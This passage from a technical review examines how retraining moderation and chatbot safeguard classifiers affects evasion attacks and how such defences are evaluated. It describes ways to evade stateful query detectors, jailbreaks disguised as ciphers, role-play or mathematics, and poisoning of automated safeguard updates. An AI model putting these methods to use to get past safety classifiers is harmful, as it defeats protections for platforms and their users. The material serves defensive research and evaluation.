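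The update interval in the model, *n*, is the number of posts altered between updates, so the effect of a weekly update depends on how many posts someone alters each week. Someone who alters 20 has *n* = 20 and could never save as many queries as training uses. If 500 people like this shared one trained attacker, *n* would be 10,000, and the average per post, including training, would be at most 39 queries under the lower figure for training queries. Updates therefore deter large organisations least.

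### Whether a platform can interrupt the training

Platforms rarely publish how often they change their classifiers. In their BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues assumed that a deployed model probably gets frequent updates to keep up with current topics. This is plausible, but an update that trains a classifier on this month's news may not remove the weaknesses an attacker has found, such as how it reacts to a misspelt or emotive word.

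Computing time is a minor obstacle for the attacker. XARELLO's adaptation phase took between 18 and 42 hours on a single graphics processor, depending on the task and the victim classifier. With unlimited queries, an attacker could retrain within two days of an update to the classifier.

Limits on posting are a much greater obstacle. At 50 posts per account per day, 320,000 queries take 6,400 account-days. An attacker with 1,000 accounts would finish in just under a week, and would need 32 days for 1.6 million queries. If the platform changed its classifier every week, the shorter training run would finish shortly before the first update, while the longer one could never finish against a single version. The calculation also assumes that the platform reveals the scores XARELLO learns from, and that the attacker loses no accounts even though the classifier frequently flags their rule-breaking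 posts.

### Detecting an attack from its queries

A platform can also look for the attack itself. An attacker searching for an adversarial example has to submit many slightly different versions of the same post, which few ordinary users do. A detector that stores earlier queries can detect this pattern even if each query looks harmless on its own. Most research on these "stateful" defences concerns images.

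*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the approach for services that show users only a verdict. Its detector keeps each account's recent images. A neural network converts every image into 256 numbers, chosen so that similar-looking images have similar numbers. When a new image arrives, the detector calculates its average distance from the 50 most similar images from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary images would trigger it 0.1% of the time.

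Two attacks were tested on a classifier for small photographs. One needed about 325,200 queries per adversarial example and triggered 6,377 detections, while the other needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. The detector caught both attacks about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a detector that compares 50 neighbours. It would raise the number of accounts needed for the attack with fewer queries from one to nearly 300.

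Chen and colleagues then designed attacks specifically to evade the detector, for example by changing the brightness of each query or passing it through a neural network trained to make it look different without changing its label. The neural network worked best, succeeding in 76% of attempts and reducing detections to 97 per adversarial example. An attacker could avoid detection entirely by waiting for the stored images to expire, but if the service kept them for 100 hours, waiting 97 times would take more than a year.

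Buying new accounts is far quicker. At 8 cents each, the average price of a phone verification for a Meta account, 97 accounts would cost less than $8. The detector is a serious obstacle where an account requires a credit card or an annual fee, but it adds little expense on a social network where accounts are this cheap.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, built a detector that doesn't depend on accounts. It compares each image with the recent queries of all users, and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning whoever sent them. To do this quickly, it reduces every image to a short fingerprint:

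1. It rounds the pixel values, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It slides a window along the row of pixels and turns each overlapping segment into a hash, a number that reveals nothing about the pixels it came from.
3. It keeps 50 of these hashes, selected by a rule that an outsider can't predict.
4. It rejects the image if more than 25 of its hashes also appear in the fingerprint of an earlier one.

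In tests with five attacks on four image classifiers, Blacklight usually detected an attack within 2 to 7 queries, though one slow attack took 19 to 48 to detect. When Blacklight rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues ran the same attacks against the 2019 detector, assuming that attackers would continue from new accounts. The attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The older detector cleared its memory after each detection, so it caught fewer than 2% of the attack queries.

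Blacklight also has to clear its memory periodically. An attacker could stop after each rejection and resume once the memory is cleared. With a daily reset, the fastest of the five attacks would take 1,092 days this way.

Such a detector would be most effective against the adaptation phase, which a frozen test does not count. XARELLO submits up to 25 versions of each practice text per epoch, or up to 500 over all of training, and no version differs from the original by more than five tokens. A platform that compared new posts with old ones would very likely notice this. Blacklight handles only images, but its fingerprints are based on earlier methods for detecting plagiarism and spam, so a text version is feasible.

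The attack phase leaves far fewer traces. To imitate very efficient attacks, Li and colleagues thinned their recorded attacks to 10 queries each. Blacklight still detected three of the five attack methods at least 91% of the time, but the other two only 48% and 31% of the time. Attacks that rewrite whole sentences would be even harder to recognise. On propaganda, TREPAT-simple's successful rewordings had an average character similarity of only 0.46 to the original, compared with 0.83 for XARELLO's, so many would share few fingerprints with earlier attempts.

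A detector that treats near-copies as attacks would also stop many ordinary posts on a social network, where thousands of people post the same meme with different captions or paste the same appeal with a different name at the end. Li and colleagues kept false positives below 0.1%, but on standard collections of test images, which contain few near-copies. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a broad class of such detectors, a given false-positive rate limits the share of attacks they can detect. A platform could stop fewer ordinary posts by checking for near-copies only among posts that its classifier has flagged, but an attacker's harmless-looking queries would then escape the check.

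Later attackers got past such detectors by adapting their queries. Work on better detectors has continued, for example in *AdvQDet* (2024), which also compares each new query with the most similar earlier one. Checking query histories can make it harder to train an attacker on a live platform, but the image experiments don't show how much harder it would be for text.

### Training on a private copy

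An attacker can train away from the platform. BODEGA already allows for a surrogate, a private substitute classifier that the attacker can query without limit and that changes only when the attacker changes it. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* mentions a simpler possibility, in which the filtering system is available openly enough for the attacker to run a copy.

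Once the attacker has a surrogate, the adaptation phase costs much less than it would on a live platform. If a live platform closed accounts after seven flags and its classifier flagged a third of the queries, 1.6 million queries would cost about $6,100 in replacement accounts. On a surrogate, the attacker needs 18 to 42 hours of computing, which costs $36 to $84 at an assumed $2 an hour, plus the cost of training the surrogate. At that price, the attacker could afford to repeat the adaptation phase after every update.

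Query limits and detectors based on query histories don't work against this preparation. Chen and colleagues point out that their method by definition can't detect an attack carried out entirely offline. It can interfere only if the attacker needs the platform's answers to build the surrogate. The researchers tested such an attack, which trained a small surrogate for each image on the target classifier's decisions. It used 8,192 queries per image, triggered 82 detections and succeeded 14% of the time.

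The attacker still has to know when the platform's classifier has changed and how to update the surrogate to match, but someone outside the company can't see the new training data or threshold. Over time, the surrogate would resemble the real classifier less and less, and its usefulness would depend on how well attacks developed against it work on the real one.

### How much carries over to another classifier

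Researchers call this property transfer. Przybyła and colleagues have made two statements about it that are hard to reconcile. In the XARELLO paper, they defend publishing their code by arguing that adversarial examples "are not transferable" and work only against the model the attacker used to find them. In the BODEGA paper, they expect the results of attacks on BERT to apply to other classifiers built on BERT, because similar systems share weaknesses as well as strengths.

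Neither paper measures transfer. Both statements could be partly true, since an altered text might fail against a second classifier even if the same attack method finds another that works just as easily. But other experiments show that the first statement is too strong as a general rule.

Chen and colleagues measured transfer between two image classifiers with different designs but the same training data. They created adversarial examples on one and submitted them to the other without querying it first. They also tested a version of the second classifier that they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples made against several other models.

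| Images submitted | Ordinary classifier wrong | Hardened classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| Altered in a single step, any wrong label counts | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Altered by a stronger search, any wrong label counts | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Altered by a stronger search, one chosen label counts | 18.8% | 1.0% |

The rows that count any wrong label are closer to moderation, where a post is either flagged or not. In those rows, well over half of the examples transferred to the ordinary classifier. Hardening largely stopped the transfer, since the altered images fooled the hardened classifier about as often as it misjudged unaltered ones. But hardening also nearly doubled the errors on unaltered images, which a moderation platform would find hard to accept.

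*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when the target model changes during an attack. It criticises the usual tests on the grounds that a fixed attacker and a fixed defender give misleading results, as the understatement argument also holds. In its experiments, the defence answered each query with a model picked at random from a small set, so the target could change after every query. The attacker had full access to whichever model had just answered and used it to improve an altered photograph, for up to 20 rounds.

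Changing the model often helped surprisingly little. Against a single ordinary model, the attacker won after an average of 2.2–2.4 rounds, depending on the model's design. Switching between three designs raised the average to 4.6. For models hardened against attacks, switching raised it only from 8.1–8.5 rounds to 9.7. These averages cover only the games that the attacker won.

Ahmed and colleagues traced the problem to a similarity between the models. The changes that the attack made against two different designs pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same direction, so what the attacker learned from one model was useful against the next. Switching between models could even weaken the defence. A mixture of an ordinary and a hardened model of the same design lasted about 5.7 rounds, while the hardened model alone lasted 8.4.

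This is evidence against the claim that an attacker's knowledge becomes worthless when the target model changes, but the conditions unusually favoured the attacker. All the models had learned from the same photographs, and the attacker could inspect their internals. The set of models also stayed the same, whereas a platform that retrains its classifier can add examples of recent attacks to its training data. Ahmed and colleagues suggest training the models to differ from one another in the directions that attacks exploit.

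For text, the best recent evidence comes from EvoHarmBench, where about half of the posts rewritten to evade one leading language model also evaded another company's model. Given the models' average miss rates without rewriting and after a direct attack, a little under half of the benefit of rewriting carried over. Transfer was even stronger between the detectors of AI-written text, where a paraphrasing model trained against one detector evaded three others at least 84% of the time.

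None of these percentages can be used as *r* in the cost model, because they give the share of altered posts that still work, while *r* measures how much training an attacker saves. Even if half of the altered posts stop working after an update, an attacker who knows the general method may need only a few hundred queries to replace them.

Transfer between companies may also be a poor guide to transfer between two versions of one company's classifier. The new version usually keeps most of the old training data and often the same design, so it probably shares more weaknesses with the old version than two companies' models share with each other. That would make *r* high and the error of a frozen test small. But a platform can train the new version on the posts that got past the old one, which would remove the weaknesses the attacker relied on most.

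## What happens to attacks when the classifier is retrained

Retraining a classifier on the posts that got past it should stop other posts from getting through the same way. How much this protects a platform depends on how long the update takes and how attackers respond to the new version. Researchers have tested this mainly with offensive messages and jailbreaks (prompts written to make a chatbot produce forbidden content).

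### The update cycle and its delays

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies updates the safeguard classifier it sells for chatbots. Its security team discovers a new attack, analysts assess it, annotators label fresh examples, and engineers retrain and release the classifier. When this was done by hand, each threat took between a few days and two weeks, and the company could handle only three or four new threats a month.

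Sangfor has since automated most of the work. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming a threat and collecting examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training texts in 5 hours, a second program checks and selects them in 3 hours, and training takes 6. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needs an extra round of correction, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

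These times start when somebody notices the attack. Noticing it is often the hardest part, because a post that evades the classifier doesn't appear among the flagged ones. Sangfor learns about new jailbreaks from customers, its own tests, research papers and security forums. It also looks for new kinds of harmful content by searching for clusters of conversations that differ from its training data, but staff review a cluster only once it has at least 30 conversations. An attacker who needs only a few successes could finish before then.

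Testing the new version adds to the delay. Sangfor releases it only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 falls when the classifier misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones.

### People who attack each new version

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues give the clearest evidence that updates make a classifier harder to evade. They trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would let through. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier and had workers attack the new version, then repeated this once more. Workers could earn five points per game, with two tries for each point. They saw the classifier's verdict after every try, so they could adapt to each version,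 but only over a few attempts.

| Round | Classifier under attack | Messages that passed | Messages per success | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 74.3% | 1.3 | 4.56 |
| 2 | Retrained once | 31.1% | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| 3 | Retrained twice | 18.3% | 5.5 | 1.60 |

From the second round on, a message also had to pass the original classifier, but this made almost no difference because less than 1% of all messages got past only the newer version. The cost of a success rose about fourfold over the next two updates, which a test that ended after the first round would have missed. The workers wrote new messages rather than disguising ones the classifier had already caught, so their successes are not quite evasions in the usual sense.

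Each retrained classifier caught only some of the attacks that had evaded the previous version. Dinan and colleagues kept 100 messages from each round out of training, all of which the current classifier had missed. The next version caught 70% of those from round 1, 57% from round 2 and 50% from round 3. These results required training on attacks. A classifier trained on 3,000 offensive messages that workers had written without trying to evade a classifier caught 8% of the third-round messages.

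The researchers then changed the task so that workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it offensively. The workers' average score rose from 1.60 to 2.89. In one example, somebody says that they love to read, and the reply is "reading the menu doesnt count". The reply is not offensive by itself, and the classifier processed only single messages. Retraining on such replies gave an F1 of 59.0 when the classifier still received only the reply, and 66.4 when it also received the conversation. A platform facing such attacks would have to change the classifier's input as well as its training data.

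*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports four rounds of attacks on a hate speech classifier. Twenty trained annotators produced about 10,000 texts in each round, and the researchers retrained the classifier between rounds. The classifier misclassified 54.7% of the texts in the first round, then 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%.

These figures include harmless texts that the classifier flagged, so they aren't evasion rates. The annotators also had less opportunity to adapt than the setup suggests, because in rounds 2 to 4 they produced half of the texts by editing existing ones just enough to reverse the correct label, without seeing the classifier's output.

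Vidgen and colleagues think the error rate may have stopped falling because the annotators were improving too, and say it probably understates how much the classifier improved. Their results on a fixed set of fourth-round texts suggest that the updates were also achieving less. The classifier attacked in round 2 had an F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, of 60.9. The next one scored 74.8 and the final one 76.0.

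They also found that a classifier performed substantially worse on texts by annotators whose work wasn't in its training data. It had evidently learned some habits of particular writers. A platform that retrains on posts by its most persistent attackers may therefore gain less protection against new attackers.

### Learning from a few examples

Those experiments used hundreds or thousands of new attacks for every update. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence given only one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, using different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained a safeguard classifier on the results. They adjusted its threshold to keep the overall refusal rate unchanged.

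The success rate of new attacks using the same methods fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants that the classifier hadn't seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15. For example, one method hides the request in a code, with a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes in the training examples and Morse code in the variants. Without the imitations, the average success rate over both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with them.

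Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance to represent attackers adapting to the update. Nobody attacked the updated classifier, saw what it blocked and tried something else. So the factor of 15 measures how well the update generalises, and a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often. Peng and colleagues also warn that responding quickly isn't enough if a single success can cause serious harm. The approach is therefore more suitable for blocking spam than for blocking, say, instructions for a weapon.

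Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured retraining over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained one detector on the first month and left it unchanged. They retrained a second one every week, using its own verdicts on that week's prompts as labels. With both set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the retrained one 99.7%. The unchanged detector's miss rate was about 14 times as high.

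The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. Most of its jailbreaks come from a website where users voted for prompts that worked against chatbots, so the changes over time reflect what was popular there. The result shows how a frozen classifier performs over time when attacks change for reasons other than evading it, but not what happens when people rewrite their prompts in response to an update.

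Retraining less often lowered the detector's catch rate more when the labels were less accurate. In a harder version of the test, the detector started with one week of human labels and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. With correct labels, it caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 99.6% when retrained every two months. When it was retrained on its own labels, it caught 97.3% with weekly retraining and 95.5% with retraining every two months, which was the same as without retraining. After two months, the jailbreaks had changed too much for the old version to label them reliably.

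### Attacks that the update has never seen

A high detection rate on familiar attacks is a poor guide to how well a classifier will detect new ones. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on jailbreaks from two automated methods that weren't in its training data. Of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer from a chatbot, it caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other. A slower monitor caught 51% and 79% by combining each suspicious prompt with other harmful requests to see whether it got those answered too. The monitor could supply examples for the next update, but only after the first attacks had succeeded.

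The Sangfor results show the same thing over a series of updates. The table gives the F1 scores on five threats in the order the company dealt with them. It omits an earlier update, which covered prompts rewritten in classical Chinese.

| Threat | Original classifier | Just before the update for this threat | Just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
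| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updates made for earlier threats raised the classifier's score on a later threat by 3 to 11 points, while the update made for that threat raised it by 11 to 74. After five updates, the classifier was still poor at recognising requests disguised as mathematics. The scores after each update come from fixed collections of texts, mostly real traffic, and no attacker tried to evade the new version. Ming and colleagues also tested three jailbreak techniques using separate examples reproduced from published attacks, and the final version scored between 92 and 97 on those.

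In *DARWIN* by Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), the attacker adapts to each new version of the safeguard classifier. An attack program builds up a collection of ways to disguise harmful prompts, tries them on the current classifier and uses the results to choose and revise its disguises. The researchers then train the classifier on the program's output, and the cycle repeats. They also save copies of the attack program and the classifier at several stages and test them against each other.

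The classifiers and the attackers both improved against earlier versions of each other. In one pairing, an attacker with 150 strategies got past a classifier from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time. Qi and colleagues also tested kinds of attack that they had excluded from training. These succeeded 54% of the time against the 50-strategy classifier but 26% against the 200-strategy one, so some of the protection carried over. They succeeded 49% of the time against a classifier that had trained against the same 50 strategies throughout. A test with last year's attack program would miss most of what newer attackers can do and make the defence look stronger than it is.

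### Training on simulated attacks

Developers can retrain a classifier without waiting for real evasions. In adversarial training, they run an attack program on the classifier and add the altered texts to the training data with their original labels. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to detectors of abusive language. Its attack, ToxicTrap, replaces or misspells the words that most influence the detector, changing no more than a tenth of the text. ToxicTrap evaded one detector on over 98% of the posts it tried, using about 49 queries per post.

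Adversarial training, which trains a detector on the output of attacks, made toxicity detectors more robust, including against attacks not used in the training. The researchers compared training on the output of one attack with training on several. They then attacked the hardened detectors again, so the attack program could search for new weaknesses. In one example, a detector gave "The village idiot" a toxicity score of 92.8%. The ToxicTrap attack replaced "idiot" with a cruder insult, and the score fell to 0.07%. After adversarial training, the altered phrase scored 86.8%.

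This method relies on the original labels still being correct after the texts are altered. One variant of the attack, which took its replacement words from a language model, changed a slur to produce "You're officially a wolf now". If developers add that sentence to the training data as abuse, they train the detector to flag harmless text. Bespalov and colleagues preferred a different source of synonyms, but any attack program makes some such mistakes, so checking that the altered texts keep their meaning is as necessary for training data as for counting evasions.

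People also find disguises that a word-replacing program wouldn't. When Dinan and colleagues had 100 first-round attack messages annotated, 23% used negation, 19% used figurative language and 14% required knowledge of the world. None contained profanity. A program that swaps words one at a time is unlikely to turn an insult into a metaphor, so a classifier can do well against it and still be easy for a person to evade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which draws on experience operating safeguard classifiers, warns that relying on synthetic tests alone can fit a system too closely to a few test cases, and recommends regular attacks by human testers as well.

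### When an update makes the classifier worse

The classifier in the 2019 experiment became harder to evade after retraining, but it also flagged more harmless comments. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85% to 71% after three updates. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the original version caught 815 and wrongly flagged about 141 harmless ones, while the final version caught 861 and wrongly flagged about 346. Dinan and colleagues didn't hold the false positive rate constant, so some of the improvement in the contest could have come from the classifier being stricter.

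False positives can rise after one update and fall after later ones. In the hate speech study, the classifier got worse at recognising harmless texts on HateCheck, a separate collection of test cases, after its first update. It labelled 91% of the hateful cases correctly but only 67% of the harmless ones. By the final version, the figures were 95% and 93%. A platform that had released the version from the first update would have flagged many harmless posts until the next one.

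Sangfor's experience suggests how to avoid this. Its original classifier wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts, and the update reduced that to under 2%. The training data included harmless prompts in the same style, along with some that the old version already handled correctly. Leaving out the latter raised the false positive rate for help with gambling from 1.5% to 8.8%.

An update can also introduce weaknesses. The classifier that had been retrained twice missed all 100 third-round messages that Dinan and colleagues kept for testing, but the version before it would have caught 22. Some of the weaknesses that workers found in the newer version were therefore new. The older version wasn't necessarily better, since the workers had been looking for messages that the newer one would miss. Running both versions would have caught the 22 messages, but it would also have produced the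 false positives of both.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that bugs in the software around the classifier sometimes created effective jailbreaks by themselves. Testing a private copy of the classifier would not reveal these bugs, so developers have to test the complete system again after an update, even if the new classifier performed well on its own.

### Poisoned training data

Anyone whose posts may become training data has some influence over the next version of the classifier. An attacker can use this influence to damage it, which researchers call poisoning.

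*Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attack that exploits retraining. An attacker sends spam full of words that are common in ordinary mail, from an address that the filter's operator already knows as a source of spam. The operator correctly labels the messages as spam, and the filter learns to treat the ordinary words as suspicious. In an experiment with a naive Bayes filter, the false positive rate became very high when such messages made up 5% of the training data. In a related attack, the spammer includes distinctive words until the filter relies on them to detect spam, then leaves them out.

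Platforms that can't label every post may ask people to label the ones about which the classifier is least certain, because those labels improve it the most. This method is called active learning. An attacker who can guess where the classifier is uncertain can submit posts designed to be selected. Miller and colleagues found that this could reduce the classifier's accuracy even if people labelled every selected post correctly. Choosing some posts by other criteria largely defeated the attack, with little loss of efficiency.

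They doubt that an outsider could easily control 5% of the training data, and their own experiment used a simple classifier and gave the attacker a great deal of knowledge. The danger is greater for systems that update without human checks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automatically searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers, and judges the datasets partly by their popularity. Someone could try to poison it by publishing a misleading dataset and making it look popular. At Sangfor, a person has to confirm each threat before training begins, which reduces this risk but adds some delay.

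### Random variation is not an update

An update uses evidence about attacks to change how the classifier treats all later posts. Some defences instead vary their decisions at random, for example by adding different noise to an image each time they classify it. This variation doesn't draw on evidence about attacks, and it may let a blocked post through when someone submits it again.

Suppose a classifier has an independent 5% chance of passing a particular rule-breaking post each time it is submitted. The chance that it catches the post ten times in a row is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so someone who submits the post up to ten times has about a 40% chance of getting it through. With up to 50 attempts, the chance is about 92%. If a classifier has no random variation and misses 5% of posts, it misses the same 5% every time, so resubmitting an unchanged post doesn't alter the result.

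*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tests a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. When the defence drew new noise for each query, its accuracy fell as the attacker kept resubmitting the same image, but repetition didn't help if the noise was the same every time. The paper calls the attacker's advantage from repetition the nag factor.

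The 40% figure is the most an attacker could expect from ten attempts with an average chance of 5% each. If half the posts had a 10% chance per attempt and the other half had none, about 33% would get through within ten attempts. At 5% per attempt, an attacker would have an average of 19 queries flagged before each success. If the platform closes an account after seven flags, that uses up nearly three accounts, which cost only about 22 cents in total at 8 cents each. A platform can stop this particular attack by storing its verdict on a post and applying it to exact copies.

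In one experiment by Lucas and colleagues, a defence that removes noise from images got most of its protection from cleaning the image, though randomness also seemed to help. The defence classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise each time, and 67% when it always used the same noise. Alternating between only two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns worked as well as fresh noise.

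Adding noise to the scores an attacker sees is no more reliable. Bakos and colleagues tested a setting where the traffic sign classifier gave its true confidence in the predicted sign but random values for all the others. For some signs, their trained attacker did up to 20% better here than in the other settings, though not consistently across the three classifiers.

### Which way the frozen test errs

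The direction of the error depends largely on when the test takes place and which attacks it includes. Suppose attackers switch to a new technique every 30 days. It succeeds 80% of the time until the platform releases an update, and 5% of the time afterwards. If the update takes *d* days and attackers post at a steady rate, their average success rate is

(*d* × 80% + (30 − *d*) × 5%) / 30.

With an update after 2 days, the average is 10%, and after 14 days it is 40%. A frozen test of the new technique before the update gives 80%, which makes the live defence look much weaker than it is. A frozen test after the update, using only techniques the platform already knows, gives 5%, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. If the platform takes 30 days or more to update, the true figure is 80%. The averages, which use invented rates, also depend on attackers continuing to use the old technique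 after the update. If most of them post in the first few days, the average will be higher.

A test on a frozen classifier tends to understate how hard the live one is to evade if the test's attacker has practised on the same version without paying for the practice, and if the platform notices evasions quickly and its updates also catch variants. The test overstates the difficulty if it uses old or purely automated attacks while people are inventing new ones, if later updates introduce gaps or use poisoned training data, or if the live classifier's decisions vary and the test submits each altered post only once.

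The same test can both understate and overstate how hard a classifier is to evade. XARELLO's query count leaves out its training, so it understates the effort evasion takes, but a person who rewrites the whole post might get past the classifier where XARELLO fails. Unless a platform measures both effects, it can't assume that they cancel out.

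## Measuring a defence that changes during the test

Ideally, a researcher would test how well a live defence resists evasion by attacking the real platform for several months, through several updates, because that is the defence attackers face. But the platform may change halfway through a test, close the researcher's accounts and show the successful evasions to its users. A frozen copy is much easier to work with, because other researchers can repeat the test and no user sees the posts.

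In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion call simulation a strong limitation of their work on TREPAT, but see no clear alternative. They argue that attacking real services to test how well they block misinformation could cause significant harm. It would break the services' terms, would be illegal in most countries, and could spread more misinformation if an attack succeeded. The risk of spreading misinformation applies only if other people can read the posts.

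### Outside tests of deployed systems

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, looked for a platform where they could hide their test posts from other users. Of the 43 large platforms they surveyed, only Reddit and Twitch allowed this and had moderation tools that were advanced enough. They chose Twitch, a live-streaming site where viewers chat alongside the video. Streamers can switch on AutoMod, which uses machine learning to hold back unwanted messages. The researchers opened channels that nobody else watched and sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. One program sent the messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third collected AutoMod's reports of blocked messages.

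At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. When the researchers took 110 of the missed messages and replaced the names of groups with slurs, AutoMod blocked all of them. They also had a language model make small changes to 50 offensive phrases that AutoMod had blocked. For some kinds of change, it blocked only 4% of the altered phrases. These results show serious gaps, but they don't give an attack cost, because nobody used AutoMod's verdicts to search for a version that would pass.

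The live test also revealed defences that a copy of AutoMod would have left out. Some messages, including 54.8% of the hateful ones about sex, sexuality and gender, appeared neither in the chat nor in AutoMod's reports. Shukla and colleagues suspect that a platform-wide filter had removed them first. Twitch also kept banning the test programs, even though they stayed within its message limits, so the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts. Such bans add to an attacker's work, but the researchers could only guess at what triggered them.

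AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages. When the researchers sent the same 100 again, mixed with harmless ones, it blocked the same 35, as a frozen classifier would. A live system can therefore give repeatable results for a while, and researchers can easily check whether it still does by resending old messages.

The researchers knowingly broke Twitch's terms of service. They relied on *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 US court case that they say protects such research, and they told Twitch about their findings before publication. Testing in a hidden channel prevents harm to other users, but the test may still be illegal in other countries.

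Testing a commercial moderation service is simpler because customers can send texts through its API and receive a score or verdict without publishing anything. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports an audit of five such services with more than five million queries. The services often treated words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hate speech, and flagged too many posts that argued against hatred.

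Yang and colleagues tested ten moderation systems in their main experiment, including commercial APIs and models that anyone can download. The systems caught 45% to 100% of the original harmful texts, depending on the system and the type of harm. With one query per text, no system caught more than 17% of the altered texts in any category, though 92% of readers still recognised the harmful content. With up to three queries, the systems caught less than 1% of the altered texts, and more than 86% of readers still recognised the content.

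An attacker who needs only three attempts can stay well below most posting limits. But some of the texts that passed had also passed before they were altered, so not all of them count as successful evasions. The readers knew they were looking for harmful content, so people scrolling through a feed might notice less of it. The experiment also tested only the classifiers, without the account penalties and human review that a platform might add.

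### Interfaces that change without notice

One of the ten systems was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving users a version number or a list of changes.

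Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of these changes in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had scored with Perspective by September 2020. The number of texts with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a drop of 49%, although its counts give 46%. Only 232 texts moved from below the 0.5 threshold to above it.

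The changes also altered comparisons between language models. The HELM benchmark, then about six months old, had used Perspective to measure how often 37 models produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same answers, the results changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

An update to the classifier during an evasion test could look like a successful attack. Suppose a researcher collects 100 posts that the classifier flags, and after an update it passes 46 of them unaltered. An attack that leaves the posts unchanged would then appear to succeed 46% of the time. To rule this out, the researcher has to resubmit the original post immediately after the altered one passes, and count a success only if the classifier still flags the original.

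Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set, a fixed collection of texts that researchers rescore whenever they add a new result. If the control scores change, researchers have to rescore the older results too. For an evasion test, the control set should contain rule-breaking posts, harmless posts and altered posts that previously got past the classifier. The harmless posts show whether an apparent improvement in robustness comes from flagging more of everything.

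If the service returns only verdicts, posts just above or below the threshold make the best controls, because even a small update can change their classification. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its method finds inputs for which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two outputs, then monitors for changes in how often each appears. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only a model's output.

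Such checks are worth making even in a short test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 language model endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) for more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. These were mostly general-purpose models, so the rate may differ for moderation services. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the system a company describes in its compliance documents may no longer be the one it provides to customers.

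Perspective will remain active only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare other classifiers with these scores, but after the shutdown they won't be able to score newly altered posts, so nobody will be able to repeat or extend an attack on Perspective. OpenAI's free moderation service could cause similar problems because OpenAI may change which model the name "omni-moderation-latest" refers to. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers.

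### A test across dated versions

A platform can avoid much of the dilemma by saving every version of its classifier and testing an attacker against them in the order they were released. The attacker then faces a defence that changes as the real one did, and others with access can repeat the test because the saved versions stay the same.

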